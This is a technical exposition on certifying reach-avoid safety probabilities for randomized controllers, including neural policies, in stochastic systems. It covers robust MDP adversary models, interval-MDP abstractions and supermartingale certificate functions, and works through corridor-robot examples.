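The robot needs randomness to achieve 0.5. If it always went left, the adversary would block the left corridor and the robot would fail in either order. Randomizing can therefore raise the best reach-avoid probability when the set is s-rectangular, although it could not when the plant law was known and the state fully visible. Grand-Clément also shows that if the set is convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its laws, the controller never needs to mix more than $d+1$ actions in a state, where $d$ is the set's dimension in that state. Mixtures of the two blocking laws form a line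 segment, so $d=1$ and two actions are enough. With an sa-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The gap is smaller for the corridor robot and its draught. Suppose the robot starts in the centre and $w$ has a mean between −0.3 and 0.3, with the usual standard deviation of 0.4. If the draught can't respond to the draw of $e$, the worst case is a steady mean of 0.3 to one side, and the robot leaves the corridor with probability 0.0084. If the draught always blows in the direction of $e$, the probability is 0.0160. (Such a draught also makes $e$ and $w$ statistically dependent, but the analyst needs only the limits on its mean, not a joint law.)

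### Several rounds

Over a whole run, the one-step value goes into the backward recursion:

$$V_k(x) = \mathbf 1_{X_T}(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x)\,\inf_{T \in \mathcal M_x} \int\!\!\int V_{k+1}(x')\,T(dx' \mid u)\,\pi(du \mid x).$$

$V_0(x_0)$ is a sound lower bound even if the environment remembers the whole past. The proof only requires that at each step, given the past and the current draw, the plant follows a law that the adversary could have picked without seeing that draw. Gusts can therefore persist across steps, provided that their law given the past stays in the set.

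Suppose the robot now faces three forks in a row, and entering a blocked corridor ends the run. One controller flips a new coin at each fork. Another picks at random at the first fork and, if that choice works, repeats it at the other two.

| Position of the block | Fresh coin at each fork | One random choice, then repeat |
|---|---|---|
| same side for the whole run | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| may change, set before each choice | 1/8 | 0 |
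| may change, set after each choice | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the middle row can occur even if the environment can't observe the current choice. If the left corridor is blocked at the first fork and the right one at the second, every run that survives the first fork by going right fails at the second, because it goes right again. Controllers that hold one draw of weights or noise over several steps can have the same weakness. The held draw must be part of the state, as it must when the plant law is known, but the analyst now also has to decide whether the adversary can observe it, and it is always sound to assume that the adversary can.

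The recursion can also be too pessimistic, because it lets the adversary change the law at every step. Suppose a robot meets two forks, each with one side blocked, and goes left with probability 0.9 at the first and 0.1 at the second. If the same side is blocked at both forks, the robot succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, whichever side that is. The recursion returns $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, because it lets the adversary block the left corridor at the first fork and the right one at the second.

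For infinite runs with discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, this problem does not arise. Grand-Clément proves that if the policy depends only on the current state and the set is s-rectangular, the worst law can be the same at every step. The same theory covers a finite horizon if each step has its own copy of the states, but the worst law may then differ between steps.

A similar loss occurs when one unknown quantity, such as a friction coefficient, affects every state. The recursion uses the worst friction for each state separately, even though the true friction is the same in all of them. Grand-Clément shows that, for a convex set, the recursion gives the exact best guaranteed value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions if and only if the set is s-rectangular. For other sets it still gives a valid lower bound, but computing the exact worst case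 can be NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

### What each side knows

Verifying a fixed controller is easier than finding the best one, because a controller with memory may learn which law the adversary has picked. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, work out when the recursion still gives the best guaranteed value. They consider three levels of information for each side, which gives nine combinations for each type of set and controller. A history-dependent player uses the whole past, a Markov player the current state and the time, and a time-homogeneous player only the current state. The adversary also sees the sampled action if the set is sa-rectangular.

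| Ambiguity set | Controller | Combinations in which the recursion is always valid |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | random or deterministic | 9 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, convex | random | 9 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, not convex | random | 7 of 9 |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | deterministic | 6 of 9 |

The recursion is always valid when the adversary has at least as much information as the controller. Failures occur when the controller has more information and can exploit it.

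One of their counterexamples is like the two-corridor game, except that a right choice earns one point and a wrong choice loses one point instead of ending the run. The adversary must keep the same law forever, so a controller can choose at random in the first round, repeat that choice if it was right or switch if it was wrong, and win every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and two steps per round, this controller's expected total is about 3.8, whereas the recursion gives 0.

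If the ambiguity set also contains mixtures of the two laws, learning no longer helps the controller. The adversary can commit to a law that places the block by a fair coin toss in every round, so the controller learns nothing about the second round from the first. This is why the recursion holds again for random controllers when the ambiguity set is convex.

A deterministic controller can still gain an advantage by using the plant's randomness. In another counterexample, the plant passes through one of two states with equal probability before the game starts. A controller that remembers which state it was can use that memory as a coin flip. A Markov adversary can't observe the memory, so the controller does better than the recursion predicts, even with a convex set.

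For time-homogeneous adversaries, Wang and colleagues propose a policy that first explores to estimate the plant's law and then acts on the estimate. Its average reward approaches the best possible as the discount factor approaches 1. However, the theorem assumes that the controller can get from any state to any other under every law in the set. A reach-avoid problem doesn't satisfy this assumption, because entering the unsafe set ends the run.

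Wang and colleagues use a shop's inventory to explain the difference between s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets. Each day, the shop orders stock and customers buy an uncertain amount. An s-rectangular set lets the adversary choose the law of demand based on the current stock but not on the size of today's order, which is a natural assumption. An sa-rectangular set would also let demand fall whenever the shop orders a lot and rise whenever it orders little. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, say that this gives the adversary "excessive power" and makes the model unrealistic.

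Grand-Clément adds a weaker adversary that must choose before seeing even the current state. With an s-rectangular set, this restriction makes no difference, because the adversary can prepare a separate choice for each state in advance. With other sets, it must choose based on a belief about the plant's current state.

### Games between controller and disturbance

Control engineers often let the disturbance respond to the control input, unlike in the inventory example. *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) models the plant as a game with a control input, an adversarial input and separate random noise. The adversary moves second, since its policy takes both the state and the control input as arguments. The method covers requirements that a finite automaton can check within a fixed number of steps, including reach-avoid, where the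 automaton only has to record whether the run has reached the target, failed or done neither.

For a given state and control input, each value of the adversarial input gives one law for the next state, and these laws form an ambiguity set. The set is sa-rectangular because the adversary chooses again for every control input. Grand-Clément describes the same structure as a turn-based game in which the controller moves at each state and the adversary moves at each state-action pair.

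Zhong and colleagues let the adversary move second because the guarantee then holds however the disturbance behaves, and because this order is crucial for the existence of deterministic policies in their framework. For a fixed deterministic controller, the before and after values are equal, so the order doesn't weaken the bound. But the bound can be too pessimistic when an engineer applies the same tools to a controller that samples its actions. At the fork, such a tool would report a success probability of 0 for the random robot, even if someone had placed the block before the robot chose its action.

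### Which adversary to assume

Assuming the weaker adversary, which can't react to the controller's random draw, requires a physical justification. The clearest is that the disturbance is already fixed when the controller samples its action, as with parked cars or a block placed overnight. A reaction delay can also justify the assumption. A person who takes 200 milliseconds to react can't respond within a 20-millisecond control step, and any later response counts as a reaction to the past, which the s-rectangular model allows. But if the robot executes a half-second chunk of actions from one draw, the person can react while the robot is still executing that chunk.

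The draw must also be unpredictable, because an opponent that can reconstruct the random number generator's output can tailor its action to the draw, even if it acts before the controller does.

Some disturbances depend on the action even though nothing reacts to it. For example, a motor's overshoot may grow with the size of the command. An s-rectangular set can describe such disturbances if the engineer knows how the laws for different commands are related, perhaps through one unknown coefficient. If the laws are unrelated, the set is sa-rectangular, so the weaker adversary gives no better bound. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a junction, where turning left, turning right and going straight lead to different surroundings. They consider an sa-rectangular set natural here because the uncertainty about one road is mostly unrelated to the uncertainty about the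 others.

Hidden variables are another reason to choose the adversary carefully. If the model omits a persistent variable, such as a gust or another driver's intentions, the plant's behavior appears to depend on its history. Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent adversary for such cases, and the recursion is valid for it in all four rows of their classification.

Wrongly assuming the stronger adversary makes the bound too low and obscures the benefit of randomizing, while wrongly assuming the weaker one can produce a false guarantee. At the fork, assuming the weaker adversary would give a certified probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0. In the draughty corridor, the same mistake would understate the one-step failure probability by almost half.

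Occasional leaks do less damage. If the environment sees the draw with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, whatever the draw and the past, the weaker-adversary bound still holds after it is multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, much as the truncation inequality uses the factor $q^N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, the factor is 0.905. If a person at the fork sees the robot's choice one time in five and blocks it, the success probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

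An engineer who is unsure about the order of choice can compute the stronger-adversary bound first. This bound is often easier to compute because the minimization is done separately for each action. If it meets the safety requirement, the controller meets the requirement under either order.

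## Bounds from finite abstractions

The backward recursion requires a calculation at every state, and a continuous plant has infinitely many. A finite abstraction divides the state space into a finite number of cells and gives each cell a single bound that holds for every state inside it. A computer can then carry out the recursion, but states in the same cell behave differently, so the bound has to allow for the worst of them.

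### From cells to intervals

Suppose we cut the corridor into three cells, each one metre wide, and treat everything beyond the walls as a fourth, unsafe cell. (In general, any cell that overlaps the unsafe set must count as unsafe, and only cells entirely inside the target may count as target.) For each position, the closed-loop kernel gives the exact probability of landing in each cell. These probabilities vary with the starting position within a cell, so we record the smallest and the largest. For example, the probability of staying in the middle cell is 0.683 from its centre and 0.625 from either edge.

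| From | To left | To middle | To right | To outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle | 0.067–0.302 | 0.625–0.683 | 0.067–0.302 | 0.003–0.006 |
| right | 0.006–0.067 | 0.302–0.625 | 0.302–0.625 | 0.006–0.067 |

The left cell is the mirror image of the right one. Together these rows form an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition probability can take any value in a given interval. The probabilities in each row must sum to one (*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, 2025). A cell in such a model can have several actions, but here the controller is already part of the kernel, so each cell has only one.

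*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the main alternative, a finite model with a single probability for each transition. The analyst then has to compute the discretization error separately and subtract it at the end. According to *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025), this gives more conservative guarantees than building the error into the intervals.

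Most plants have no convenient formula for the kernel, so Gracia and Lahijanian also cut up the noise. For each cell $s$ and each piece $c$ of the noise, they compute a set $R(s,c)$ that contains every state the plant can reach from $s$ with noise in $c$. If this set lies entirely inside a cell $s'$, the probability of $c$ counts towards the lower end of the interval for $s'$. If the set touches $s'$ at all, it counts towards the upper end:

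$$\underline P(s,s') = \sum_{c\,:\,R(s,c)\subseteq s'} \Pr[c], \qquad \overline P(s,s') = \sum_{c\,:\,R(s,c)\cap s'\neq\emptyset} \Pr[c].$$

Their controllers are deterministic functions of the history. But the dynamics may be nonlinear in the noise, so a randomized controller also fits their setting if we treat its random seed as an extra coordinate of the noise.

If the noise law is unknown, the intervals can be estimated from data. The tool *DARSY* (2026) builds intervals that are all correct with probability at least $1-\beta$, and its final bound holds with the same confidence.

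### Solving the interval model

Let $L_k(s)$ be the bound for cell $s$ at step $k$. It is 1 for target cells and 0 for unsafe ones, and at the last step it is 0 for all the others too. For every other cell at an earlier step,

$$L_k(s) = \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal P(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,L_{k+1}(s'),$$

where $\mathcal P(s)$ contains all the distributions that the intervals allow. Finding the minimum is easy: start with every probability at its lower end, then hand out what remains to the cells with the lowest bounds first.

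The result is sound because the true distribution is always one of the candidates. For a state $x$ in cell $s$, let $p_x(s')$ be the true probability of landing in $s'$. If the bounds hold at step $k+1$, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_k(x) &= \int V_{k+1}(x')\,K(dx' \mid x) \\
&\ge \sum_{s'} p_x(s')\,L_{k+1}(s') && \text{the bounds hold at step } k+1 \\
&\ge L_k(s) && p_x \text{ lies in } \mathcal P(s).
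\end{aligned}
$$

The robot only has to stay inside the corridor, so all three inner cells start with the value 1. For a robot that starts in the centre, the table compares the results with the bounds from truncating the combined noise and from adding up tail probabilities.

| Steps | Truncating $e+w$ | Three cells | Six cells | Adding tail probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.911 | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.990 |
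| 3 | 0.762 | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| 5 | 0.523 | 0.862 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| 10 | 0.239 | 0.709 | 0.833 | 0.916 |

An abstraction with only three cells gives a much better bound than truncation, because it keeps the noise random and takes the worst case only over the robot's position within its cell. Adding tail probabilities gives a better bound still, but it requires a formula for the robot's distribution at every step. Such formulas exist for linear systems with Gaussian noise, but rarely for other systems.

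With three cells, the worst distribution that the intervals allow is the true one at the cell's outer edge. The bound is therefore the survival probability of a robot that is moved to the outer edge of its cell after every step. With six cells, no single position produces the worst distribution, because different intervals reach their worst ends at different positions. Removing this mismatch by using the true distributions at the outer edges would raise the ten-step bound only from 0.833 to 0.842. The true probability is about 0.93, so most of the gap comes from the width of the cells.

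Narrower cells reduce that loss, but halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$ in a system with $n$ state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, the one-variable corridor has 100 cells, while a plant with four variables has 100 million.

### Policies that sample from a neural network

The corridor controller has a known Gaussian law, whereas a neural network's action probabilities can vary across a cell in complicated ways. Bacci and Parker dealt with this in 2022 for policies that choose among a finite number of actions. Their network gives each action $j$ a score $z_j$, and the policy picks that action with probability

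$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

For each cell, they find the highest and lowest score of every action using mixed-integer linear programming, which optimizes a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. The method suits their networks because each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. A variable that is 0 or 1 records which, and the rest of the network is linear. A policy with three actions requires six optimizations per cell.

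The upper bound on an action's probability combines its own highest score with the lowest scores of the others, and the lower bound does the reverse. If the score for braking lies between 0.5 and 1 and the score for coasting between 0 and 0.2, the probability of braking lies between 0.574 and 0.731. The true range may be narrower, since the extreme scores can occur at different states. (The formula printed in the paper uses one minus the other actions' lowest scores, which is probably a misprint. If the scores were exactly 0 and −3 throughout a cell, it would give an "upper bound" of 0.018 on a probability of 0.953.)

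If an interval is too wide, the method splits the cell. It samples 1,000 states in the cell, picks the action whose probability varies most, and searches for the straight cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. It repeats this until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold. The samples only guide the cuts, and the optimizer computes the final intervals, so an unlucky sample can't make the result unsound.

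The soundness theorem states that the highest failure probability in the interval model is at least the true failure probability, for every starting state in the cell. The proof in the appendix sets every transition to the upper end of its interval, although these values usually add up to more than one. The theorem still holds, because the policy's true probabilities at any state lie within the intervals and add up to one, so the maximum can't be lower than the failure probability they give.

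Bacci and Parker tested three systems. In the bouncing-ball task, the policy hits a ball to stop it from coming to rest. In the cruise-control task, the controlled car must not hit the car ahead, which travels at 28 m/s. In the pendulum task, the pole must stay within a range from which the controller can still bring it upright. The bounds below are upper bounds on the probability of failure.

| System | Steps | Loosest bound (time) | Tightest bound (time) |
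|---|---|---|---|
| bouncing ball, few starting states | 20 | 0 (2 min) | 0 (1 min) |
| bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | 0.63 (30 min) | 0 (33 min) |
| cruise control | 7 | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.031 (152 min) |
| inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 (71 min) | 0.057 (69 min) |

The policy and the plant are the same within each row, so the differences come entirely from the abstraction. For the ball with many starting states, replacing rectangular cells with octagonal ones lowered the bound from 0.63 to 0 and took three minutes longer. A bound of 0.62 is therefore weak evidence that the cruise control is dangerous. The horizons are also short. They were typically the longest the method could handle within three hours, even though the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

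### When the action may fail

The plant in these experiments is deterministic. Bacci and Parker write that their model "could easily be extended" with other discrete sources of chance, such as actions that fail.

Bacci and Parker had already studied such failures for deterministic policies in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their model gives each action a probability distribution over what the machine actually does. An action may fail, so that nothing happens, or it may stick and happen twice. They split each cell until the policy takes the same action throughout each part. The transition probabilities are then exact, so the model needs no intervals. As in the later work, the model's highest failure probability is an upper bound on the true one.

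Combining the two models seems to require only multiplication, but careless multiplication makes the intervals too wide. Suppose a policy brakes with a probability $p$ between 0.6 and 0.7, depending on where in its cell the car is, and the brake works with probability 0.9. There are two ways for the car not to brake:

| What happens | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| the policy doesn't brake | $1-p$ | 0.30–0.40 |
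| the policy brakes, but the brake fails | $0.1p$ | 0.06–0.07 |
| sum of the two ranges | | 0.36–0.47 |
| true probability of not braking | $1-0.9p$ | 0.37–0.46 |

The sum is too wide because both paths depend on the same $p$. A probability of 0.47 would require the policy to brake in the same state with probability 0.6 on one path and 0.7 on the other.

In this example, requiring the probabilities to add up to one recovers the exact bounds. The car can brake in only one way, with probability $0.9p$, so the interval for braking is exactly 0.54 to 0.63. The probability of not braking is one minus the probability of braking, so it lies between 0.37 and 0.46.

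The rule doesn't help if both outcomes have several paths. Suppose an automatic system brakes with probability 0.1 whenever the policy doesn't. The true probability of not braking is now $0.1p + 0.9(1-p)$, which lies between 0.34 and 0.42. Adding the bounds for each path gives 0.33 to 0.43 for not braking and 0.57 to 0.67 for braking. These intervals are consistent with a total of one, so the rule doesn't narrow them.

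Averaging over the plant's possible responses to each action before looking for the worst $p$ avoids the problem. If success means that the car brakes, the command to brake succeeds with probability 0.9 and giving no command succeeds with probability 0.1. The worst case is $p = 0.6$, with a success probability of exactly $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. Bacci and Parker's definition adds up the intervals of all the actions that lead to the same cell before solving the model. Multiplying in the failure probabilities at that point would lose the dependence on $p$.

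Gracia and Lahijanian found a similar loss when only the plant is random. In their example, the noise has five equally likely pieces, and one of them always leads to one of two particular cells. But the separate intervals for these cells allow both probabilities to be zero. They instead use a set-valued model, which gives the pair of cells a probability of 1/5 and lets the adversary choose only between the two. They prove that, for the same cells and noise pieces, this model is never looser than the interval model.

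The set-valued model also works for the original braking example. Suppose the policy draws a seed uniformly between 0 and 1 and brakes if the seed is below $p$. It then always brakes when the seed is below 0.6 and never brakes when the seed is above 0.7.

| Seed | Brake works (0.9) | Brake fails (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | brakes: 0.54 | doesn't brake: 0.06 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | either: 0.09 | doesn't brake: 0.01 |
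| above 0.7 | doesn't brake: 0.27 | doesn't brake: 0.03 |

The entries where the car certainly doesn't brake add up to 0.37, and adding the uncertain entry gives 0.46, so the true range is 0.37 to 0.46. Each entry relies on the seed and the brake being independent.

Small errors in one step grow over a run. If the car with the automatic system crashes after failing to brake ten times in a row, the exact upper end of 0.42 gives a crash probability of at most 0.00017, and the path-by-path value of 0.43 gives 0.00022, which is 27% higher. The width of the interval matters more, because the crash probability is only 0.00006 if $p$ is really 0.65 wherever the car goes. Splitting the cell reduces both errors. With $p$ between 0.64 and 0.66, the two upper bounds fall to 0.000077 and 0.000081.

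### Uncertain weights in the plant model

Wicker and colleagues run a backward recursion over cells for a deterministic controller and a Bayesian plant model with additional Gaussian noise. Because the model redraws its weights at every step, each step of the recursion has to average over them.

That average has no closed form, so they look for weights that are good for a whole cell at once. For each cell $s$ and step $k$, the algorithm works as follows:

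1. Choose a threshold $v$, such as the highest bound that any nearby cell has at step $k+1$.
2. Draw a set of weights from the network's distribution and put a small box around it.
3. Compute limits on where the plant can land from any state in $s$, with any weights in the box and any noise up to a fixed size.
4. Keep the box if every cell within those limits has a bound of at least $v$ at step $k+1$.
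5. After many draws, add up the probability of all the boxes kept, counting overlaps only once.

If $H$ is the union of the boxes kept, $q$ the distribution of the weights and $\eta$ the probability that one coordinate of the noise stays within its limit, the new bound is

$$L_k(s) = v\,\eta^n \int_H q(d\theta).$$

Any threshold gives a sound bound, but a poor choice gives a low one. Truncating the plant noise introduces the factor $\eta^n$, which the recursion applies at every step. With the stated value $\eta = 0.99$ and four state variables, this factor is 0.961, so the bound for a start 20 steps from the goal can't exceed 0.45.

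In the main experiments, a controller steers a point mass around obstacles. The state has two position and two velocity variables. Wicker and colleagues compare an ordinary learned controller with one they optimized for the bound.

| Obstacles | Controller | Simulated success | Average bound | Share of cells with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| one | optimized | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
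| three | learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| three | optimized | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| zigzag | learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| zigzag | optimized | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

The optimized controllers are safer in simulation and much easier to certify. Some of the averages are surprisingly high, though. In the second row, the cells with a positive bound must average about 0.98, but the bound for a cell outside the goal can't exceed 0.961. Either a large share of these cells lie in the goal, or the experiments used a larger $\eta$ than the paper states.

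A high bound can also reflect an overconfident model. For the learned controller and one obstacle, the average bound was 0.212 when the weight distribution came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method. It was 0.399 when the distribution came from variational inference, which fits a Gaussian. Wicker and colleagues note that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. So the higher bound isn't evidence that the real system is safer.

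Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores. Deeper networks gave looser bounds, with the average falling from 0.811 with one layer to 0.621 with three. Drawing more weight boxes raised the three-layer average to 0.867 but took 1.5 times as long. An earlier version, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), includes a car with 25 state variables. Ten divisions per variable would produce $10^{25}$ cells, so results at that size have to rely on very coarse cells or cover only part of the state space.

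A random controller would add one more average to each step. Suppose we cut the range of the action noise into pieces $E_1, \dots, E_J$ and find a separate set of good weights $H_j$ for each piece. If the action noise, the weights and the plant noise are independent, a sound bound is

$$L_k(s) = v\,\eta^n \sum_{j=1}^{J} \Pr[e \in E_j] \int_{H_j} q(d\theta).$$

This takes about $J$ times as many checks. Using a single piece that covers most of the noise needs fewer checks, but it treats the action noise as a worst-case disturbance within that piece.

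### Later methods and their limits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, avoid intervals for the policy by training it on cells instead of exact states. The network then gives the same action probabilities throughout a cell, so one evaluation per cell is enough to find them. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method. In the braking example, $p$ would be a single number, so no dependence would be lost. But the designer has to train the controller this way from the start, so the method can't certify an existing controller that responds to exact states.

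If the plant is already a Markov decision process, cells may be unnecessary. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) combines such a plant with a trained stochastic policy and passes the resulting model to Storm, a program that computes probabilities in such models. This method handles randomness in both the policy and the plant, but a continuous plant would first need to be abstracted.

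*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) groups states by which of a chosen set of logical conditions they satisfy, and refines the groups when the analysis produces a false alarm. The method gave useful upper and lower bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour in cases where encoding the problem for leading model checkers was ineffective.

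No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a neural policy that samples its actions and a continuous plant with its own noise in one interval abstraction. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) list none in their overview of methods in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They also conclude that verifying behaviour over many steps scales much worse than checking single decisions, which is what most of the mature tools do.

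The missing combination doesn't require a new theory. If the controller draws fresh noise at every step, its seed adds a coordinate to the noise rather than the state, so the number of noise pieces grows but the number of cells doesn't. Weights that the controller keeps for a whole run are harder to handle because they belong to the state. Cutting each of just 100 weights into two ranges would multiply the number of cells by about $10^{30}$.

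## Bounds from certificate functions

A certificate function assigns each state a number that roughly measures danger. If that number tends to fall at each step, a short argument gives a bound on the reach-avoid probability. The analyst has to find a suitable function and check one step of the system from each state, but doesn't need the grid of cells or the backward recursion.

### Four conditions

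Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduce a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its current value.) To certify a probability of at least $p$, where $p<1$, a function $V$ must meet four conditions:

1. $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
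2. $V(x) \le 1$ in every permitted starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ in every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the expected value of $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in one step from every state outside the target where $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$.

For $p = 0.9$ the threshold is 10. If a gambler starts with one euro, can't go into debt, and plays a game that loses money on average, the chance of ever holding ten euros is at most one in ten. The same reasoning limits the plant's chance of reaching an unsafe state.

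Badings and colleagues give a short proof. Stop the run at the first step $\sigma$ at which the plant is in the target or $V$ has reached the threshold. Until then the expected value of $V$ drops by at least $\varepsilon$ per step, but $V$ can't go below zero. The average stopping time is therefore at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, and the run stops with probability 1. At that moment,

$$
\begin{aligned}
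\tfrac{1}{1-p}\,\Pr\big[V(x_\sigma) \ge \tfrac{1}{1-p}\big] &\le \mathbb{E}[V(x_\sigma)] && \text{Markov's inequality} \\
&\le V(x_0) && \textbf{expected decrease} \\
&\le 1 && \text{condition 2.}
\end{aligned}
$$

So the run stops at or above the threshold with probability at most $1-p$. Otherwise it stops in the target. It has visited no unsafe state on the way, because $V$ is at or above the threshold in every unsafe state. The bound has no time limit.

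### Actions, weights and plant noise in one inequality

Žikelić and colleagues state the fourth condition for a deterministic controller, so their expectation covers only the plant noise. But the proof uses nothing about the next state except the expected value of $V$ there. The same theorem therefore holds for a random controller if the expectation covers everything random in the step:

$$\int\!\!\int\!\!\int V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\;\mu(dw)\;\pi_\theta(du \mid x)\;q(d\theta) \;\le\; V(x) - \varepsilon.$$

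An individual action may raise $V$, as long as the average over all actions lowers it. This form assumes that the controller samples new weights at every step. If it keeps the same weights throughout a run, they are part of the state, and the certificate becomes a function $V(x,\theta)$.

In the corridor, try $V(x) = x^2$. The next position has mean $0.5x$ and variance 0.25, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] = 0.25x^2 + 0.25,$$

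which is below $x^2$ once $|x|$ exceeds about 0.58. Let the target be the strip within 0.6 m of the centre line, and let the robot start anywhere within 1 m of it. Outside the target, $V$ falls by at least 0.02 per step on average. It is at most 1 at the start and at least 2.25 beyond the walls, so the robot reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - 1/2.25 = 0.556$.

Now replace the average over $e$ with the worst value up to 0.9. The expected next value becomes

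$$(0.5|x| + 0.9)^2 + 0.16,$$

which is below $x^2$ only beyond about 1.89, outside the corridor. The worst-case version of the condition fails at every safe position, although the plant, the controller and the function are the same. For $x^2$ to fall anywhere inside the corridor, the limit on $e$ would have to be below 0.70.

This failure concerns only $x^2$, and another function might do better here, but not by much. If an adversary always pushes the robot outwards by 0.9, a robot that starts at 1 reaches the target safely with probability only about 0.04, so no sound certificate can guarantee a higher probability against such an adversary.

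The averaged version gives a bound of 0.556, far below the true probability from $x=1$, which is about 0.96. The function $x^4$ raises the bound to 0.80 because it grows more between the starting region and the walls. However, its expected value decreases only beyond 0.83, so the target has to extend to about 0.84.

Adding the random gain from earlier, with standard deviation 0.1, changes the expected next value of $x^2$ to $0.26x^2 + 0.25$. The point where the decrease begins barely moves, from 0.577 to 0.581.

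A quadratic certificate also needs very little information about how the noises $e$ and $w$ depend on each other. Whatever their joint distribution, the standard deviation of their sum is at most $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$. The expected next value is therefore at most $0.25x^2 + 0.49$, so the certificate still decreases in expectation when $|x| > 0.81$. Perfect correlation is the worst case here because the certificate depends on a variance, not on the probability of crossing a wall. Both noises must still have mean zero and their stated variances conditional on the past, so a lasting gust would have to be part of the state.

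### Cutting the noise into cells

When $V$ is a neural network, its expected value has no formula. Verifiers therefore cut the noise space into cells and use the largest value of $V$ that each cell can produce:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \;\le\; \sum_{C} \Pr[C]\,\sup_{\text{noise in } C} V(x').$$

The verifier bounds each supremum by passing intervals through the network layer by layer. Žikelić and colleagues require noise that either is bounded or has independent coordinates. In the second case, they convert each coordinate to a uniform random variable between 0 and 1, which maps even Gaussian noise into a finite box.

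Dividing the action noise into cells as well as the plant noise quickly increases the total number of cells. With two dimensions of action noise, two of plant noise and ten cuts per dimension, there are 10,000 cells, against 100 for the plant noise alone. The verifier repeats the sum over these cells at every point of a grid over the states. In the linear benchmark of Badings and colleagues, the first grid has up to 90,000 points and the plant noise has 144 cells, so one pass takes up to about 13 million evaluations. Adding one dimension of action noise with twelve cuts would raise that to about 156 million.

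Merging the action noise and the plant noise first avoids this growth. This is possible when, at a fixed state, the two noises affect the next state only through a sum. For example, if $x' = g(x) + Bu + w$ and $u = m(x) + e$, then $Be + w$ is a single noise with as many dimensions as $w$. The matrix $B$ may depend on the state, because the verifier treats one state at a time. The two noises must have a known joint law, which independence provides. Merging fails if the plant multiplies the noises together, or if the controller clips the action to a permitted range after adding $e$.

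Merging also tightens the bound. Let $V(x) = x^2$ inside the corridor and 2.25 outside it. When the robot is at $x=1$, $V$ is 1, and its true expected value at the next step is just under 0.5. Suppose the verifier divides the range of each noise variable into pieces one standard deviation wide, out to three standard deviations, and adds a piece for each tail.

| How the verifier cuts the noise | Cells | Bound on the expected next value |
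|---|---|---|
| $e+w$ as one noise | 8 | 0.84 |
| $e$ and $w$ separately | 64 | 0.97 |

Both bounds prove a decrease, but the bound from the separate cuts does so by only a small margin. The sum can vary by 0.7 within one cell of the separate cuts, compared with 0.5 for the merged noise.

The verifier also needs Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, to extend the result from grid points to the states between them. For a random controller, the constant must limit how fast the action changes with the state while the random seed stays fixed. If the policy returns $m(x) + s(x)z$ with Gaussian $z$ and a spread $s(x)$ that varies, no finite constant covers every $z$, so the designer has to limit $z$. A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions can jump between them as the state changes, so the verifier should instead average over the actions using their probabilities,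 which takes one term per action and no cells.

### Why network weights need other treatment

Dividing the weight space itself into cells is infeasible. The policy networks of Badings and colleagues have three hidden layers of 128 units, or more than 33,000 weights, so splitting each weight's range in two would create about $10^{10{,}000}$ cells.

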